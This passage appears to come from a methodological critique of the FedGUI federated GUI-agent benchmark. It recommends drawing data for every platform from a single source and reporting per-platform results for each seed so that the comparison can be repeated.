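5. **Crossed sources.** The same source should supply data for every platform in the comparison. FedGUI already includes OmniAct recordings from the web, macOS and Windows, so researchers could compare platform skew with balanced training on OmniAct alone. They would lose mobile and Linux, but the source could no longer explain the difference.

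6. **Results for each group.** The change on each platform should appear next to the mean, for every seed. If the desktop falls in some runs and mobile in others, the cause is probably the sequence of participants. If the desktop falls every time, a real weakness becomes much more likely.

The project's code page, *FedGUI*, provides the Full and OS datasets along with the training and evaluation scripts. Other researchers could use these to repeat the platform comparison with one participant per platform in each round, without collecting new recordings.
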